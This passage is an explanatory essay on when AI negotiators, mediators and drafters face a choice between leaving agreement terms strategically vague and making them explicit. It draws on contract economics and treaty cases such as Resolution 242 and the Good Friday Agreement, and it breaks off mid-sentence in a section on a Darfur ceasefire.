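# Strategic vagueness or explicit terms: how AI negotiators and mediators should word agreements

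## Kinds of unclear terms and the roles AI plays in agreements

Strategic vagueness means leaving a term of an agreement unclear on purpose, in order to reach or keep the agreement. Diplomats, lawyers and business people all use it. For example, two states that share a river might sign a treaty with the clause "in a drought the parties shall reduce withdrawals equitably" without ever having agreed what an equitable reduction would be. AI systems now bargain for people and firms, suggest compromises, draft agreements, carry them out and interpret them. Some of these uses call for wording that a machine can check, and others can expose a question that the parties chose to leave open. People who design these systems or judge the resulting agreements therefore need to know which terms the parties should settle before they sign and which they may leave unclear.

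### One clause in four versions

Suppose that the upstream state may withdraw 100 million cubic metres of water a year and the downstream state 40 million. The drought clause could take any of these forms:

| Kind of term | Wording | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | "In a drought the parties shall reduce withdrawals equitably." | How large a cut is equitable, and how dry a year is a drought |
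| Ambiguous | "In a drought the parties shall reduce withdrawals equally." | Whether each state cuts the same volume or the same percentage |
| Silent | "Upstream may withdraw 100 million cubic metres a year and Downstream 40 million." | Everything about droughts |
| Explicit | "If the June flow at the border gauge averages below 50 cubic metres per second, each party shall withdraw 20 per cent less than its quota over the next twelve months." | Little, unless the gauge breaks or the river falls too low for even the reduced quotas |

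Vague wording has one meaning but unclear limits. Both governments understand "equitably" to mean a fair share, but they could still argue for years about whether 15 per cent is fair. Ambiguous wording has two or more distinct readings, each of which a party can claim. If a drought forces the two states to save 28 million cubic metres between them, "equally" could mean equal volumes, which is 14 million each, or equal percentages, which is 20 million for the upstream state and 8 million for the downstream one. Each government can accept the word "equally" and tell its farmers that it won. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity. CIE, an educational publisher on Israel and the Middle East, describes it as wording that lets both sides agree without giving up their contradictory positions.

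An agreement is silent, or has a gap, when it contains no provision for a situation. An "open term" is any term whose content the parties leave for later, whether by ambiguity, vagueness or silence. An explicit term states in advance who must do what in which situation. The version with the border gauge is also a contingency clause, because it specifies what happens if a named event occurs.

Whether a term is vague or ambiguous depends partly on the people who sign the agreement. If each government already has a formula in mind and both know it, "equitably" is ambiguous in the same way as "equally".

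### Rules, standards and what a party can prove

Legal scholars describe a similar choice as one between rules and standards. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by when a command gets its content. The content of a rule is set before people act, while whoever judges their conduct sets the content of a standard afterwards. "Withdraw 20 per cent less" is a rule and "reduce equitably" is a standard. Rules usually take more work to create, but standards take more work to use, both for people deciding how to behave and for the judge who must apply them to past conduct. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate matter, so a rule may be a single percentage or a fifty-page schedule of cuts by month and crop.

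Practically every contract is incomplete, meaning that it does not settle what the parties must do in every situation. CALI's *Which Promises are Enforced?*, a casebook for law students, explains that parties have limited time to foresee and draft for an infinite number of possible events.

Sajja, Zimmermann, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, put this into mathematical form in order to test AI agents. They treat a contract ω as a set of permitted joint policies, where a joint policy π is a plan for what both parties do in each situation:

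Π^ω = {π : P(C^ω is satisfied | π) ≥ 1 − ε}

C^ω is the constraint that the contract places on the course of events, and ε is the probability of violation that the parties tolerate. A contract can be incomplete in two ways. Under-specification means that more than one policy satisfies these terms, as when a 10 per cent cut and a 20 per cent cut would both count as equitable. Unanticipated unsatisfiability means that in some situations nobody can meet the constraint, as when the treaty grants withdrawals of 140 million cubic metres but the river carries only 110 million. The scheme cannot represent ambiguity, because it gives each contract a single constraint. Anyone translating "equally" into the formula must first pick one reading, as must a programmer who turns a contract into code.

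Explicit wording does not guarantee that anyone can enforce it. A fact is verifiable if a party can prove it to a court, arbitrator or other enforcer, and Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, point out that a term can be precise or verifiable without being both. A promise of confidentiality can be precise, yet proving that somebody leaked the secret may be very expensive. Quarterly income, by contrast, is easy to prove but tracks a company's long-term profitability only roughly. The border gauge has the same weakness, since it measures flow in June, not the damage the drought does to either country.

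### Why parties leave a term open

Sometimes the parties know they disagree. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Ben-Shahar, 2004) describes negotiators who settle the easy issues, bind themselves to those, and postpone the hard ones in the hope that goodwill or a change of circumstances will help. In one case from the paper, a seller agreed to sell 16 acres of a 450-acre lot for $50,000 and left the location of the 16 acres for further agreement. Each party in such a deal wants to hold the other to the agreed terms while keeping a veto over the missing one, so neither wants a neutral outsider to pick a compromise.

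Whether waiting helps depends on the source of the disagreement. Ben-Shahar draws on a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which implies that rational people cannot keep disagreeing about a fact if they start from the same beliefs and know each other's conclusions. A lasting disagreement must then come from different starting beliefs or from information that one side cannot credibly convey. Information tends to come out over several rounds of talks, so waiting can help. But different starting beliefs may never converge, in which case the parties can only hope that the event in dispute does not happen.

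Parties can also leave a term open because settling it isn't worth the effort, rather than because they disagree. The two states could probably agree on what to do if an earthquake diverted the river, but the negotiation might take a month and the event is unlikely.

A term may also be missing because nobody noticed the gap. Katz (2005), in *Contractual Incompleteness*, observes that parties give limited attention to their negotiations and write in ordinary language, so they routinely discover a gap only once they are in a dispute over it. An experiment by Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, suggests that such gaps are common among amateurs. Pairs of people bargained by text chat over the sale of a web domain. Without AI help, only 8 of the 83 agreements contained any term besides the price. In the other group, a language model interviewed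 each side privately after the deal and proposed a revised version. All 75 proposals added terms, mostly on the timing of payment and the transfer of the domain, and both sides accepted 65 of the proposals.

People who had left those matters open because of a known disagreement would have been unlikely to accept so readily. The two groups also rated the clarity of their final agreements almost identically, at 6.17 and 6.21 out of 7, so the people who made the bare agreements evidently did not find them unclear. The stakes were small, and the experiment cannot show whether participants overlooked the details or reasonably judged that they were not worth the trouble.

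Real cases can mix these reasons. One party may notice a gap that the other has overlooked and deliberately leave it, because raising it would reveal something useful to the other side. The reason behind a gap also affects how a court or an AI interpreter should fill it.

### Five roles for AI

An AI negotiator bargains for one principal, which may be a person, firm or state. It does not need explicit terms, since language models can discuss "reasonable notice" as fluently as "thirty days". Restricting it to explicit terms can change who gains. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between language models and found that allowing only numeric offers shifted gains between the parties, and which side benefited depended on which company had made the model. AI negotiators can also leave gaps in contracts. Sajja and colleagues simulated catering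 contracts in which prices moved and food spoiled, and found that the agents did not add contingency clauses that could have improved the contract unless prompted.

An AI mediator represents none of the parties and helps them find a text they can all accept. It has no technical need for explicit terms either, and in a diplomatic dispute it might help most by suggesting a word that both governments can accept for different reasons. The mediator in Yang and Nyarko's experiment still added explicit terms every time. Its task was to improve a finished deal, and an obvious way to do that is to add details the parties had skipped.

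A drafter turns a bargain, or one side's position, into text. *Large Language Models and International Law* lists drafting proposals for new legal instruments as one of five ways language models could change international lawyers' work. A drafting model can produce vague or explicit wording on request, so which one is needed depends on whoever will use the text.

The executor carries out the agreement. Every condition must be explicit if the executor is a program running an executable contract (an agreement written as code or structured data), but looser wording may be enough if it is a language model reading ordinary prose. *Treaty-Following AI* examines language-model agents that would obey their principals except where an instruction would violate the terms of a designated treaty.

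An interpreter decides what an agreement means after a dispute arises, and usually works on its open terms. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid negotiated terms in real contracts and asked readers to predict them from the rest of the text. Lay people succeeded about half of the time, experienced lawyers 59 per cent of the time and language models 88 per cent. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that parties adopt choice-of-model clauses, which name the AI model and procedure that will interpret the agreement or fill its gaps, but they make an exception for terms on which the parties deliberately disagreed. This exception is important for strategic vagueness, because every hidden term in the experiment was one the parties had agreed on. If two governments never agreed on a drought formula, an interpreter cannot infer their choice from the rest of the treaty.

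### Where the demand for explicit terms comes from

Unlike ordinary code, language models can work with vague wording. A program can compare a flow reading with a threshold, but it cannot apply "equitably" until somebody replaces the word with a formula. So the pressure towards explicit terms comes mainly from automatic execution, audit and the limits that principals set for their agents.

Payment systems illustrate all of these. The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, or AP2, is a specification for purchases that AI agents make for people. It requires validation to run in deterministic code, which always gives the same result for the same input, even where a language model handles the rest of the transaction. Anyone who adds a new kind of limit on an agent must define the limit's type, data format and evaluation algorithm. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a related draft specification,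 gives the example of a user who asks for a racket and some balls for under $300 from a named shop. Software enforces the amount and the merchant, while brand, colour and size are included only as information.

Payments by an agent need to be auditable because nobody is watching when the agent pays. Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, lists the questions that fraud systems, dispute processes and regulators will have to resolve afterwards: what the user authorised, what the agent was allowed to do, and whether the transaction stayed within those bounds. A limit such as "nothing too expensive" gives an auditor very little to check the payment against.

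These limits bind an agent to its principal. They do not dictate the wording of the agreement between the two sides, but they can influence it. Suppose the downstream government instructs its AI negotiator to accept no cut above 25 per cent. Code can check that a draft specifying a 20 per cent cut is within the limit, but it cannot do this for a draft that only says "equitably". A cautious system would therefore reject the vague clause or send it to a human, even if the government would gladly have signed it.

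### Three positions

One position is that AI should preserve strategic vagueness. One argument for it is that a treaty with an open drought clause may be the only treaty the parties can agree on. Another comes from business contracts and applies even where precise wording would be easy. Choi and Triantis study clauses that let the buyer of a company withdraw if the company suffers a "material adverse change" before the sale closes. A threshold in the share price would be easy to draft and to prove, but it would sometimes release the buyer from a sound company and sometimes bind it to a damaged one. Under the vague clause, a buyer who withdraws leaves the seller to decide whether to sue. Lawsuits are expensive, and a seller who knows that the business is sound has a better chance of winning, so the expense mainly deters sellers with bad cases. Scott and Triantis (2005), in *Anticipating Litigation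 in Contract Design*, add that parties can make litigation more cost-effective by fixing burdens and standards of proof in the contract, which makes vague terms more attractive. The screening works only while the cost of a lawsuit stays within a certain range relative to the sum at stake, and Choi and Triantis claim only that vagueness can be the better choice.

The opposite position is that AI should press the parties to make their terms explicit. The United Nations (2012) advises mediators to make peace agreements "as precise as possible", so that fewer points remain to fight over during implementation. AI strengthens this case by making drafting less work, which weakens the excuse that a detail was not worth settling. An AI system can also point out gaps that nobody noticed. It is much less clear that it can resolve a disagreement both sides already know about. Yang and Nyarko's high acceptance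 rate does not show that it can. The contested term in their experiment was the price, which the parties had already fixed and the model left unchanged in 73 of 75 proposals.

The remaining position is to decide term by term whether to clarify. The United Nations guidance suggests this approach, since the same list that asks for precision also tells mediators to build in mechanisms for sensitive issues that the parties cannot yet resolve. The best reason for it is that terms in the same agreement can be open for different reasons. The river treaty may omit earthquakes to save time, overlook groundwater by accident, and say "equitably" in its drought clause because anything clearer would have ended the talks. An AI system that settled all three would put the treaty at risk over the drought clause, while one that settled none would leave the groundwater problem uncorrected. But deciding term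 by term requires the system to find out why each term is open, and a party that benefits from an unclear term has little reason to explain.

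## Estimating whether to settle a term now or leave it open

Negotiators who decide term by term need a way to compare an explicit term with an open one. For a single term, a simple formula gives a first estimate:

value = (1 − f)(V − qD) − c

V is the value of the deal if nothing goes wrong, f is the chance that talks fail over the term, q is the chance of a later dispute about the term, D is the cost of that dispute, and c is the cost of drafting. Having no deal counts as 0. The drafting cost is subtracted last because the parties pay it even if the talks fail.

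Suppose the two river states value their treaty at 100. They can insist on an explicit drought formula, which might end the talks, or they can sign at once with a promise to share the water "equitably".

| Drought clause | f | q | D | c | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.3 | 0 | – | 5 | 65 |
| Open, with a modest risk of dispute | 0 | 0.2 | 80 | 0 | 84 |
| Open, with a high risk of a ruinous dispute | 0 | 0.6 | 100 | 0 | 40 |

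With these figures, the open clause is better as long as qD is below fV + c, which is 35. If a dispute would cause a loss of 80, the states should leave the clause open unless they think the probability of a dispute, q, is above about 44 per cent. They only need to judge whether q is above or below that figure.

Cheaper drafting makes little difference here. Even if an AI system drafted the explicit clause at no cost, the clause's value would rise only to 70. A mediator who cut the chance of failure from 0.3 to 0.1 would raise that value to 85, slightly above the better of the two open clauses. The chance of failure tends to rise with the number of parties who must agree to the deal.

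The estimate also depends on how well off the states would be without a deal. If they already have a tolerable interim arrangement worth 60, they lose much less if talks fail, and the explicit clause is worth 83 instead of 65. Negotiators who treat every failed negotiation as a disaster will leave too many terms open.

D also depends on whose value the formula measures. If a tribunal orders one state to pay the other 20 in compensation, the two states together lose only the cost of the proceedings. An AI mediator estimating their joint value should leave the 20 out of D, while an AI negotiator working for one state should include it.

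The example assumes that nobody disputes an explicit term and that V is the same however the parties word the clause, but either assumption can be wrong.

### How the estimate changes after signing

Economists usually explain open terms by limits on what people can describe in advance and prove afterwards. *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Hart and Moore, 1985) models a buyer and a seller who sign a contract, later learn what the goods are worth and what they cost to make, and then trade. The parties cannot set a price for every possible state of the world, because that could mean describing exchange rates, strikes and the prospect of war in advance. Even when both sides know the value and the cost, a court does not. It can see whether the goods changed hands and how much the buyer paid, but not which side was responsible if the trade fell through. The parties therefore write a simple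 contract and expect to revise it.

One reason to wait is that the parties may learn more. Hart and Moore point out that parties may find out how outside events affect their costs only after working together for some time. The river states might need several years of flow records before they can agree on a drought formula. Suppose each year brings a one in ten chance of drought, and the first drought without a formula causes a loss of 80. If the states can settle the formula within three years, there is a 27 per cent chance of a drought before then and the expected loss is about 22, well below the break-even figure of 35. If they need six years, the chance rises to 47 per cent and the expected loss to about 37, so they should have settled the clause at the start. This assumes that the later talks succeed, which is more likely if the states disagree about facts than if one of them just wants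 more water.

Trust can lower both q and D, since people who have dealt well with each other tend to raise a problem before it becomes a dispute. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2013), in *More is Less*, note that parties may find it distasteful to discuss breach or default, and that doing so may breed distrust. This is a reason to postpone some questions until the parties know each other better. It is a weaker reason between governments, because an election can replace the people who trusted each other while the treaty remains in force.

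Investment usually makes an open term riskier. In Hart and Moore's model, each side can choose among many partners before signing, but once they have invested in the relationship, neither can trade with anyone else. Suppose the downstream state could build canals for 30 that would add 50 to the value of the treaty. If it expects to bargain over the open clause later and keep half the gain, it won't build, because it would spend 30 to get back 25. The two states then lose a joint net gain of 20. This loss reduces V rather than raising q, and it can occur even without a dispute.

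Bargaining power can shift as well. Hart and Moore found that, under certain assumptions, the side still willing to trade on the old terms captures the whole gain from revising them. Suppose a contract sets a price of 50 for goods worth 80 to the buyer. If the seller's costs rise to 60, the seller will refuse to deliver at 50. The buyer can wait until the last day and offer 60, which leaves the seller no profit and the buyer a gain of 20. If the seller's costs are 30 instead and the goods turn out to be worth only 45 to the buyer, the buyer will refuse to pay 50. The seller can then hold out for 45 and take the whole gain of 15.

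Real bargaining is seldom so one-sided. The result depends on each side being able to deny that it received a message, and Hart and Moore show that the parties can plan more balanced revisions if their messages are publicly recorded. Still, a party that expects to need the other side's consent later should be more eager to settle now. If the upstream state is planning a dam, it may want to leave the drought clause open until the dam is finished, so the downstream state should ask why it wants to wait.

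Parties who cannot agree on what should happen can sometimes agree on who will decide. The Nobel Prize organisation (2018) describes Hart's work as a theory of how best to allocate control rights when a contract is incomplete. A clause that gives one party the decision leaves the content open but avoids a dispute over who decides. It also gives the other party a reason to worry before it invests.

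### When an open term improves behaviour

An open term can also raise V. In *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, Bernheim and Whinston (1998) argue that when nobody can verify some part of a party's conduct, it is often best to leave other parts unspecified, even those a court could easily check. They use "ambiguity" to include vagueness and silence.

Suppose a seller can supply good quality by making an effort that costs 3. The buyer can recognise good quality but could not prove poor quality in court, so a promise of quality would be hard to enforce. The price is fixed and gives the seller a margin of 1 on each unit. The buyer would choose to order 10 units after good quality and 4 after poor quality. The seller's profit depends on whether the contract also fixes the quantity:

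| Quantity term | Profit with good quality | Profit with poor quality |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 7 units | 7 − 3 = 4 | 7 |
| Left to the buyer | 10 − 3 = 7 | 4 |

The seller does better by making an effort if the order quantity is left open, but not if it is fixed. An AI drafting tool that treated the missing quantity as an oversight and filled in "7 units" would make the contract more complete, but it would also lead the seller to produce worse goods.

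The seller chooses the more profitable quality under each contract and earns 7 either way. The improvement therefore goes to the buyer, who may have to offer a slightly better price to persuade the seller to accept an open order.

Leaving the quantity open encourages good quality only if the buyer would cut the order enough after poor quality to make the seller's effort worthwhile. If the buyer would order 8 units even after poor quality, good quality would bring in only 2 more, and the seller would not spend 3 to get it. The seller would also have no reason to spend it if the buyer had no other supplier and had to order 10 whatever the quality. The buyer also has to judge quality before ordering, and the price has to stay fixed, because otherwise the buyer could wait until the seller had made the effort and then threaten a small order to get a discount. Where these conditions fail, an open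 quantity exposes the seller to risk without improving anyone's behaviour.

### Moving costs from drafting to litigation

Scott and Triantis apply Kaplow's trade-off between rules and standards to contracts. Parties can bear the cost of making a term clear at the front end, by negotiating and drafting details, or at the back end, by arguing in court. Either way, someone has to choose a proxy, meaning a fact a court can use as evidence of whether a party kept its promise. If the term is vague, the court chooses from the proxies the two sides propose.

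The brewer Falstaff bought the distribution network of another brewer, Ballantine. Part of the price was a royalty of 50 cents on each barrel sold over six years. Since the royalty made each sale less profitable for Falstaff, the contract also required it to use its "best efforts" to maintain a high volume of sales. When the seller sued, the judge needed a benchmark for best efforts and chose the sales of two brewers of similar size in the same region. The parties had to pay lawyers to argue over the benchmark, but they had saved the expense of negotiating one in advance. Some franchise contracts do specify a benchmark, requiring an outlet to match the sales of similar outlets.

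Vague terms are common in contracts. Scott and Triantis searched a database of 24,965 contracts and found "best efforts" in 17 per cent and "reasonable" in 53 per cent. This shows that businesses accept vague terms, but not whether they judged well when to use them.

Leaving a term vague can be cheaper because the parties pay only to resolve problems that arise. Suppose a contract could run into any of twenty problems, and drafting a clause for each costs 1, or 20 in total. If there is a 30 per cent chance that one of them will lead to a dispute costing 40, the expected cost of leaving them all to a vague standard is only 12. If AI cut the drafting cost to 0.2 per clause, covering all twenty would cost 4, and explicit terms would be cheaper. But if AI also made disputes cheaper to resolve, the vague standard might still be the better choice.

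Negotiators also overestimate D if they assume that every dispute goes to trial. Scott and Triantis cite the legal economist Steven Shavell's rule that both sides can gain by settling unless the plaintiff's estimate of the judgment exceeds the defendant's by more than the combined cost of a trial. If the plaintiff expects to win 60, the defendant expects to lose 40 and a trial would cost them 30 in total, both can gain by settling because their estimates differ by only 20. If seven in ten disputes settle at a cost of 10 and the rest go to trial at a cost of 80, the average cost of a dispute is 31.

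Whether the parties or the court should choose the proxy depends on what each will know. At signing, the parties know things about their business that may be hard to convey to a judge, while the court will know what happened afterward. Scott and Triantis conclude that a vague term works best when the right proxy depends heavily on later events and those events become clear before performance is due. If a tribunal rules in October on how much water farmers should have taken in June, the ruling is useful only as far as the farmers could have predicted it when they planted in March.

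A vague term can also make cheating harder. Suppose a supplier can do good work at a cost of 1.5 or fake a single test result at a cost of 1. If the contract pays 5 for passing one named test, faking it earns 4 and good work earns 3.5. If the contract instead leaves the choice of test to a court, which is equally likely to pick either of two, faking one result earns 1.5 on average and faking both earns 3. Good work still earns 3.5 if it would pass either test, so it becomes the best choice. Scott and Triantis give the example of baseball clubs, which seldom pay players by the home run because a player might then try for one when the team needs something else.

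One side can capture the gains from this kind of uncertainty. In *Ambiguous Contracts*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2024) study a hired party who judges every action by its worst possible outcome. They prove that the hiring side can profit by making the contract deliberately ambiguous, and that this gain has no upper limit. A mediator who sees one party pressing for an unclear payment term should therefore check whether the other party is merely more cautious. Most real parties are less pessimistic than the one in the model, so the advantage will usually be smaller.

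### What proposing a clause can reveal

A negotiator might leave out a useful clause because asking for it would reveal bad news. Spier proved in *Incomplete Contracts and Signaling* (1992) that when clauses are costly to draft or enforce, private information makes contracts less complete than they would be if both parties knew everything.

Suppose four suppliers in five are reliable and fail to deliver 5 per cent of the time, while the fifth is in trouble and fails half the time. A buyer who cannot tell them apart expects a failure rate of 14 per cent. If only suppliers in trouble ask for a cap on the penalty for non-delivery, the request raises the buyer's estimate to 50 per cent, and the buyer may walk away. A reliable supplier would like a cap too, but it doesn't ask for one because it doesn't want to look like one in trouble. In the formula, proposing the clause raises f for reasons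 unrelated to its content.

Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart doubt that this explains most gaps. Many debt contracts did not provide for a general financial crisis, yet neither the lender nor the borrower knew privately that one was coming. They also note that private information usually distorts a clause rather than removing it. In a well-known model of insurance, for example, low-risk customers buy partial cover rather than none. Spier's model produces a missing clause by adding a cost of writing or enforcing it. AI drafting could therefore weaken the effect by making clauses cheaper to write, but only where enforcement is also cheap.

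Who proposes the clause also affects how much it reveals about the parties. If an AI mediator puts a penalty cap into every first draft, the cap's presence reveals nothing about either party. But a party still reveals something about itself if it asks the mediator to remove the cap or fights to keep it.

Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart suggest that an explicit term about one event can start an argument about another. In their example, a family hires a nanny on weekdays for $15 an hour and considers adding a late fee of $30 an hour for evenings when the parents get stuck in traffic. The fee would prevent arguments about lateness, but if the parents later need her for a weekend, she may think the fair rate is $30 while they think it is $15.

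In their theory, people who feel short-changed keep to the letter of the contract but put in less goodwill. If the weekend job takes eight hours, the nanny expects $240 and the parents expect to pay $120. Suppose they settle on $180. Each side feels short-changed by $60 and withholds enough goodwill that the other loses $30, so together they lose $60. Economists have looked for this resentment in experiments with rigid and flexible contracts.

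The argument applies only if the two sides would have had similar ideas of a fair rate had the agreement not included a late fee. If they would have disagreed anyway, leaving the fee out just adds a dispute about lateness. So before an AI system fills a gap, it should check which similar situations the agreement leaves open and whether the new figure would look like a precedent for them.

### Whether the parties foresee disputes

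All these calculations require the parties to have some idea of what could go wrong. A dispute nobody has thought of enters the estimate with q = 0, which makes an open term look better than it is. If the river states put the chance of a dispute that would lose them 80 at 20 per cent when it is really 60 per cent, they will value the open clause at 84 and choose it over the explicit clause, which is worth 65, even though the open clause is really worth 52.

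Maskin and Tirole (1999) argue in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* that perfectly rational parties could write good contracts without foreseeing events in detail, as long as they could forecast how much they might gain or lose. The contract could specify how to share those gains and losses, and the parties would fill in the physical details once they knew them. The river states might agree to share the farm income lost in a bad year without knowing whether the cause would be drought, silt or a burst dam. Since a court cannot observe everyone's gains and losses directly, the contract would also need a procedure that gives each side a reason to report them truthfully.

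This is mainly a criticism of economic theory, and Maskin and Tirole accept that the costs of foreseeing and describing events matter in practice. Their result is most general if the parties can commit never to renegotiate. If they cannot, it still holds in the usual models as long as the parties are at least slightly risk-averse. Hart and Moore responded in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model meant to make the idea of incomplete contracts rigorous.

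Real negotiators are unlikely to run the procedure that Maskin and Tirole describe, but they can borrow its idea of starting from consequences. A government that cannot list every cause of a water shortage can still estimate the harm from losing a fifth of its water. That gives it a rough value for D, although q remains hard to estimate. Scott and Triantis say it is hard to assess how far parties consciously anticipate litigation when they choose between precise and vague terms. They also assume that both sides are equally well informed at signing. A side that has seen many more disputes than the other may judge the risk of a vague term accurately while the other accepts the term as harmless.

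### Whether the later decision-maker is competent

Leaving a term for a court or arbitrator to decide makes sense only if the decision will be accurate enough to influence the parties' behaviour. Scott and Triantis give the example of a seller who can finish a product with ordinary or premium veneer. The premium veneer costs the seller $200 more and is worth $400 more to the buyer, so using it makes the two $200 better off in total. The contract requires premium veneer and sets damages of $400 if the seller uses ordinary veneer.

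Now suppose that the case always goes to court and the two sides spend $100 on evidence. The court finds the seller liable 75 per cent of the time if the veneer was ordinary, and slightly less than 25 per cent of the time if it was premium. The seller's expected damages are $300 for ordinary veneer and just under $100 for premium. Using premium veneer saves the seller a little over $200 in damages, just enough to cover the extra production cost. The seller therefore uses it, and the clause creates $200 of value for $100 of legal expense, even though the court is wrong about a quarter of the time.

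But the margin is thin. If the court caught only 65 per cent of the sellers who used ordinary veneer, the saving would fall to about $160, and the seller would not pay $200 to get it. The parties would still spend $100 in court for nothing. With a vague promise of "high quality", the court would also have to decide whether veneer matters, and could get that wrong too. The value of a vague term therefore depends on how often the decision-maker will catch a breach and how often it will punish someone who performed properly. The difference between those two rates, multiplied by the damages, has to exceed the cost of performing.

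Court errors can also lead a party to invest too much. If a party promises to invest $60 and the court can measure the investment only roughly, the party may spend $61 or more as a safety margin. Scott and Triantis note that some excess may still be better than underinvestment without the clause. But the two sides together gain nothing from the extra dollar except protection against the court's mistakes.

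A court may also decline to choose a proxy. Eastern Air Lines had a long-term contract with Gulf Oil that tied the price of jet fuel to a published crude oil price. After the 1970s oil crisis, government regulation kept the published price from tracking the market, and the court refused to pick a replacement. Scott and Triantis suggest that the parties could have avoided the problem by tying the price to the named index or "any other appropriate index", which would have made clear that they wanted the court to choose.

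## What treaties and peace agreements show

Treaties and peace agreements are a severe test of strategic vagueness because states and armed groups seldom have a court that both sides will obey. The parties to a business contract can usually ask a court to settle an open term, even if the court does it badly. States and armed groups must work out for themselves what an unclear term means, often while one side holds the disputed land or the weapons.

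### Resolution 242 and the missing word

In June 1967 Israel captured the Sinai Peninsula and the Gaza Strip from Egypt, the West Bank and East Jerusalem from Jordan, and the Golan Heights from Syria. Five months later the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 242 (1967)* on the terms of peace. It calls for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English version has neither "all" nor "the" before "territories", and it lists no places and gives no date. The preamble, however, stresses "the inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war".

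The delegates disagreed about the meaning on the day they voted. In the UN Security Council's meeting record, *Mideast situation* (1967), the Indian delegate took the text to require withdrawal from every occupied territory and listed the territories. Abba Eban, Israel's foreign minister, replied that the negotiators had discussed such details at length and deliberately left them out. The French delegate pointed to the French version, which is equally authentic and has "des territoires occupés", normally understood as "from the occupied territories". Lord Caradon, the British ambassador who had drafted the text, said before the vote that everyone no doubt had their own interpretation, but that only the resolution would bind them.

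According to Lynk's *Conceived in Law*, Caradon had won support by pointing the Americans and Israelis to the indefinite wording, and the Arab, Soviet-bloc and third-world delegations to the preamble. More explicit texts had already failed. In July 1967 two drafts calling for complete withdrawal won simple majorities in the General Assembly but not the required two-thirds. American and Soviet diplomats then agreed on a text that would have returned Israel to its pre-war lines. Israel opposed it, and the Arab delegations rejected it because it recognised Israel's right to exist without addressing the rights of Palestinian refugees.

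Lawyers still disagree about what the Council decided. Lynk argues that the preamble and international law require a full withdrawal. *The Misleading Interpretation of Security Council Resolution 242 (1967)*, from the JCFA, a research institute in Jerusalem, argues that the resolution does not ask Israel to leave all the territories. The phrase is ambiguous between "all" and "some". If it means "some", it is also vague, because the text doesn't indicate how much land.

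An open term about land gives the side that holds the land time to change conditions there. Egypt and Israel replaced the phrase with an explicit line in their peace treaty, which cites Resolution 242 but requires Israel to withdraw behind the old international boundary. Israel completed that withdrawal in 1982. No one agreed on such a line for the West Bank or the Golan Heights, and Israel built settlements in both. Settlement building had begun before the vote on the resolution, when Syria's delegate read out newspaper reports of new Israeli settlements in Sinai and the Golan.

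The wording "all the territories" might not have worked better, because clearer terms change little if nobody will enforce them. Lynk points out that the Security Council later adopted clearly worded resolutions on Jerusalem, the Golan Heights and the settlements, and that Israel also evaded or defied these without facing political consequences it could not manage.

### Disarmament in Northern Ireland

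The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 set up a power-sharing government after three decades of violence. It also had to deal with the weapons of paramilitary groups such as the Irish Republican Army (IRA). Its text, the British-Irish Council's *Agreement reached in the Multi-Party negotiations*, commits all participants to "use any influence they may have" to achieve disarmament within two years of the referendums. Voters approved the agreement in May 1998, so the deadline was May 2000.

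The agreement set an explicit deadline for disarmament but left the order of events unclear. A news report from the time, the Irish Times' *SF signals willingness to influence IRA on arms*, noted that the agreement did not appear to specify when disarmament would begin. Sinn Féin, the party linked to the IRA, argued that it had promised only to use its influence, and republicans expected political and security reforms to proceed alongside disarmament. Unionists refused to share power with Sinn Féin while the IRA kept all its weapons.

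In a more explicit draft from the negotiations, held by the Quill Project, which publishes negotiation records, disarmament would begin "as soon as the agreement comes into force". The final text has no such clause. This does not prove that the clause would have ended the talks, but it shows that someone had thought of specifying a start date.

The two-year deadline passed, and the British government suspended the new institutions several times. According to doc.surf's *Decommissioning in Northern Ireland*, the head of the international disarmament commission announced on 26 September 2005 that the IRA had given up all its arms. That was more than five years late. Two loyalist groups, the Ulster Volunteer Force and the Red Hand Commando, did not report finishing until June 2009.

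The unclear clause did not prevent the dispute, and probably contributed to years of unstable government. But the IRA was already observing a ceasefire, so most people could tolerate the delay. The parties had also agreed that an independent commission would monitor and verify disarmament, so they could argue about when the IRA should disarm without also arguing about who would decide whether it had.

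### Water between Israel and Jordan

The 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan is a real case similar to the river treaty used as an example above. In its annex on sharing water, the two countries promise to "cooperate in finding sources" for an additional 50 million cubic metres a year for Jordan. The annex specifies the amount but does not settle where the water will come from or who will pay for it, and it has no rule for sharing a shortage in a drought.

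Fischhendler (2008), in *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution*, concludes that the negotiators deliberately left several parts of the treaty ambiguous. One side was much more powerful, the future supply was uncertain, and both governments faced high "sovereignty costs", meaning that a concession would look like giving up control of something that belonged to the nation. Some unclear terms let each government present the treaty differently at home, which defused domestic opposition. Others let the two countries change the allocation in a crisis without renegotiating the treaty.

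During a severe drought in 1999, Israel proposed to reduce its water deliveries to Jordan. Jordan objected, and the two governments settled the dispute without reopening the treaty. Defenders of open terms hope for this kind of outcome. An explicit drought formula written in 1994 might have been badly wrong, whereas the governments in 1999 knew how much water there was.

But this flexibility does not benefit both sides equally. If one country operates the reservoir, it can reduce the flow first and negotiate afterwards, while the other has to rely on its neighbour wanting to preserve the wider peace. Fischhendler found that the ambiguity arose under unequal power, so a mediator should ask whether the weaker side chose it or could not get anything better.

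### Two versions of a ceasefire for Darfur

Unclear wording is strategic only if the parties know what they are signing. In a chapter of *Ceasefires* (edited by Clayton, Mason and colleagues, 2025), Laurie Nathan and Allard Duursma describe the ceasefire that the Sudanese government and two rebel movements from Darfur signed in N'Djamena, Chad, in April 2004. Both sides had accepted the sentence "The Sudanese government shall commit itself to neutralize the armed militia." But the government then refused to sign unless the agreement also required the rebels to gather their forces at fixed locations.

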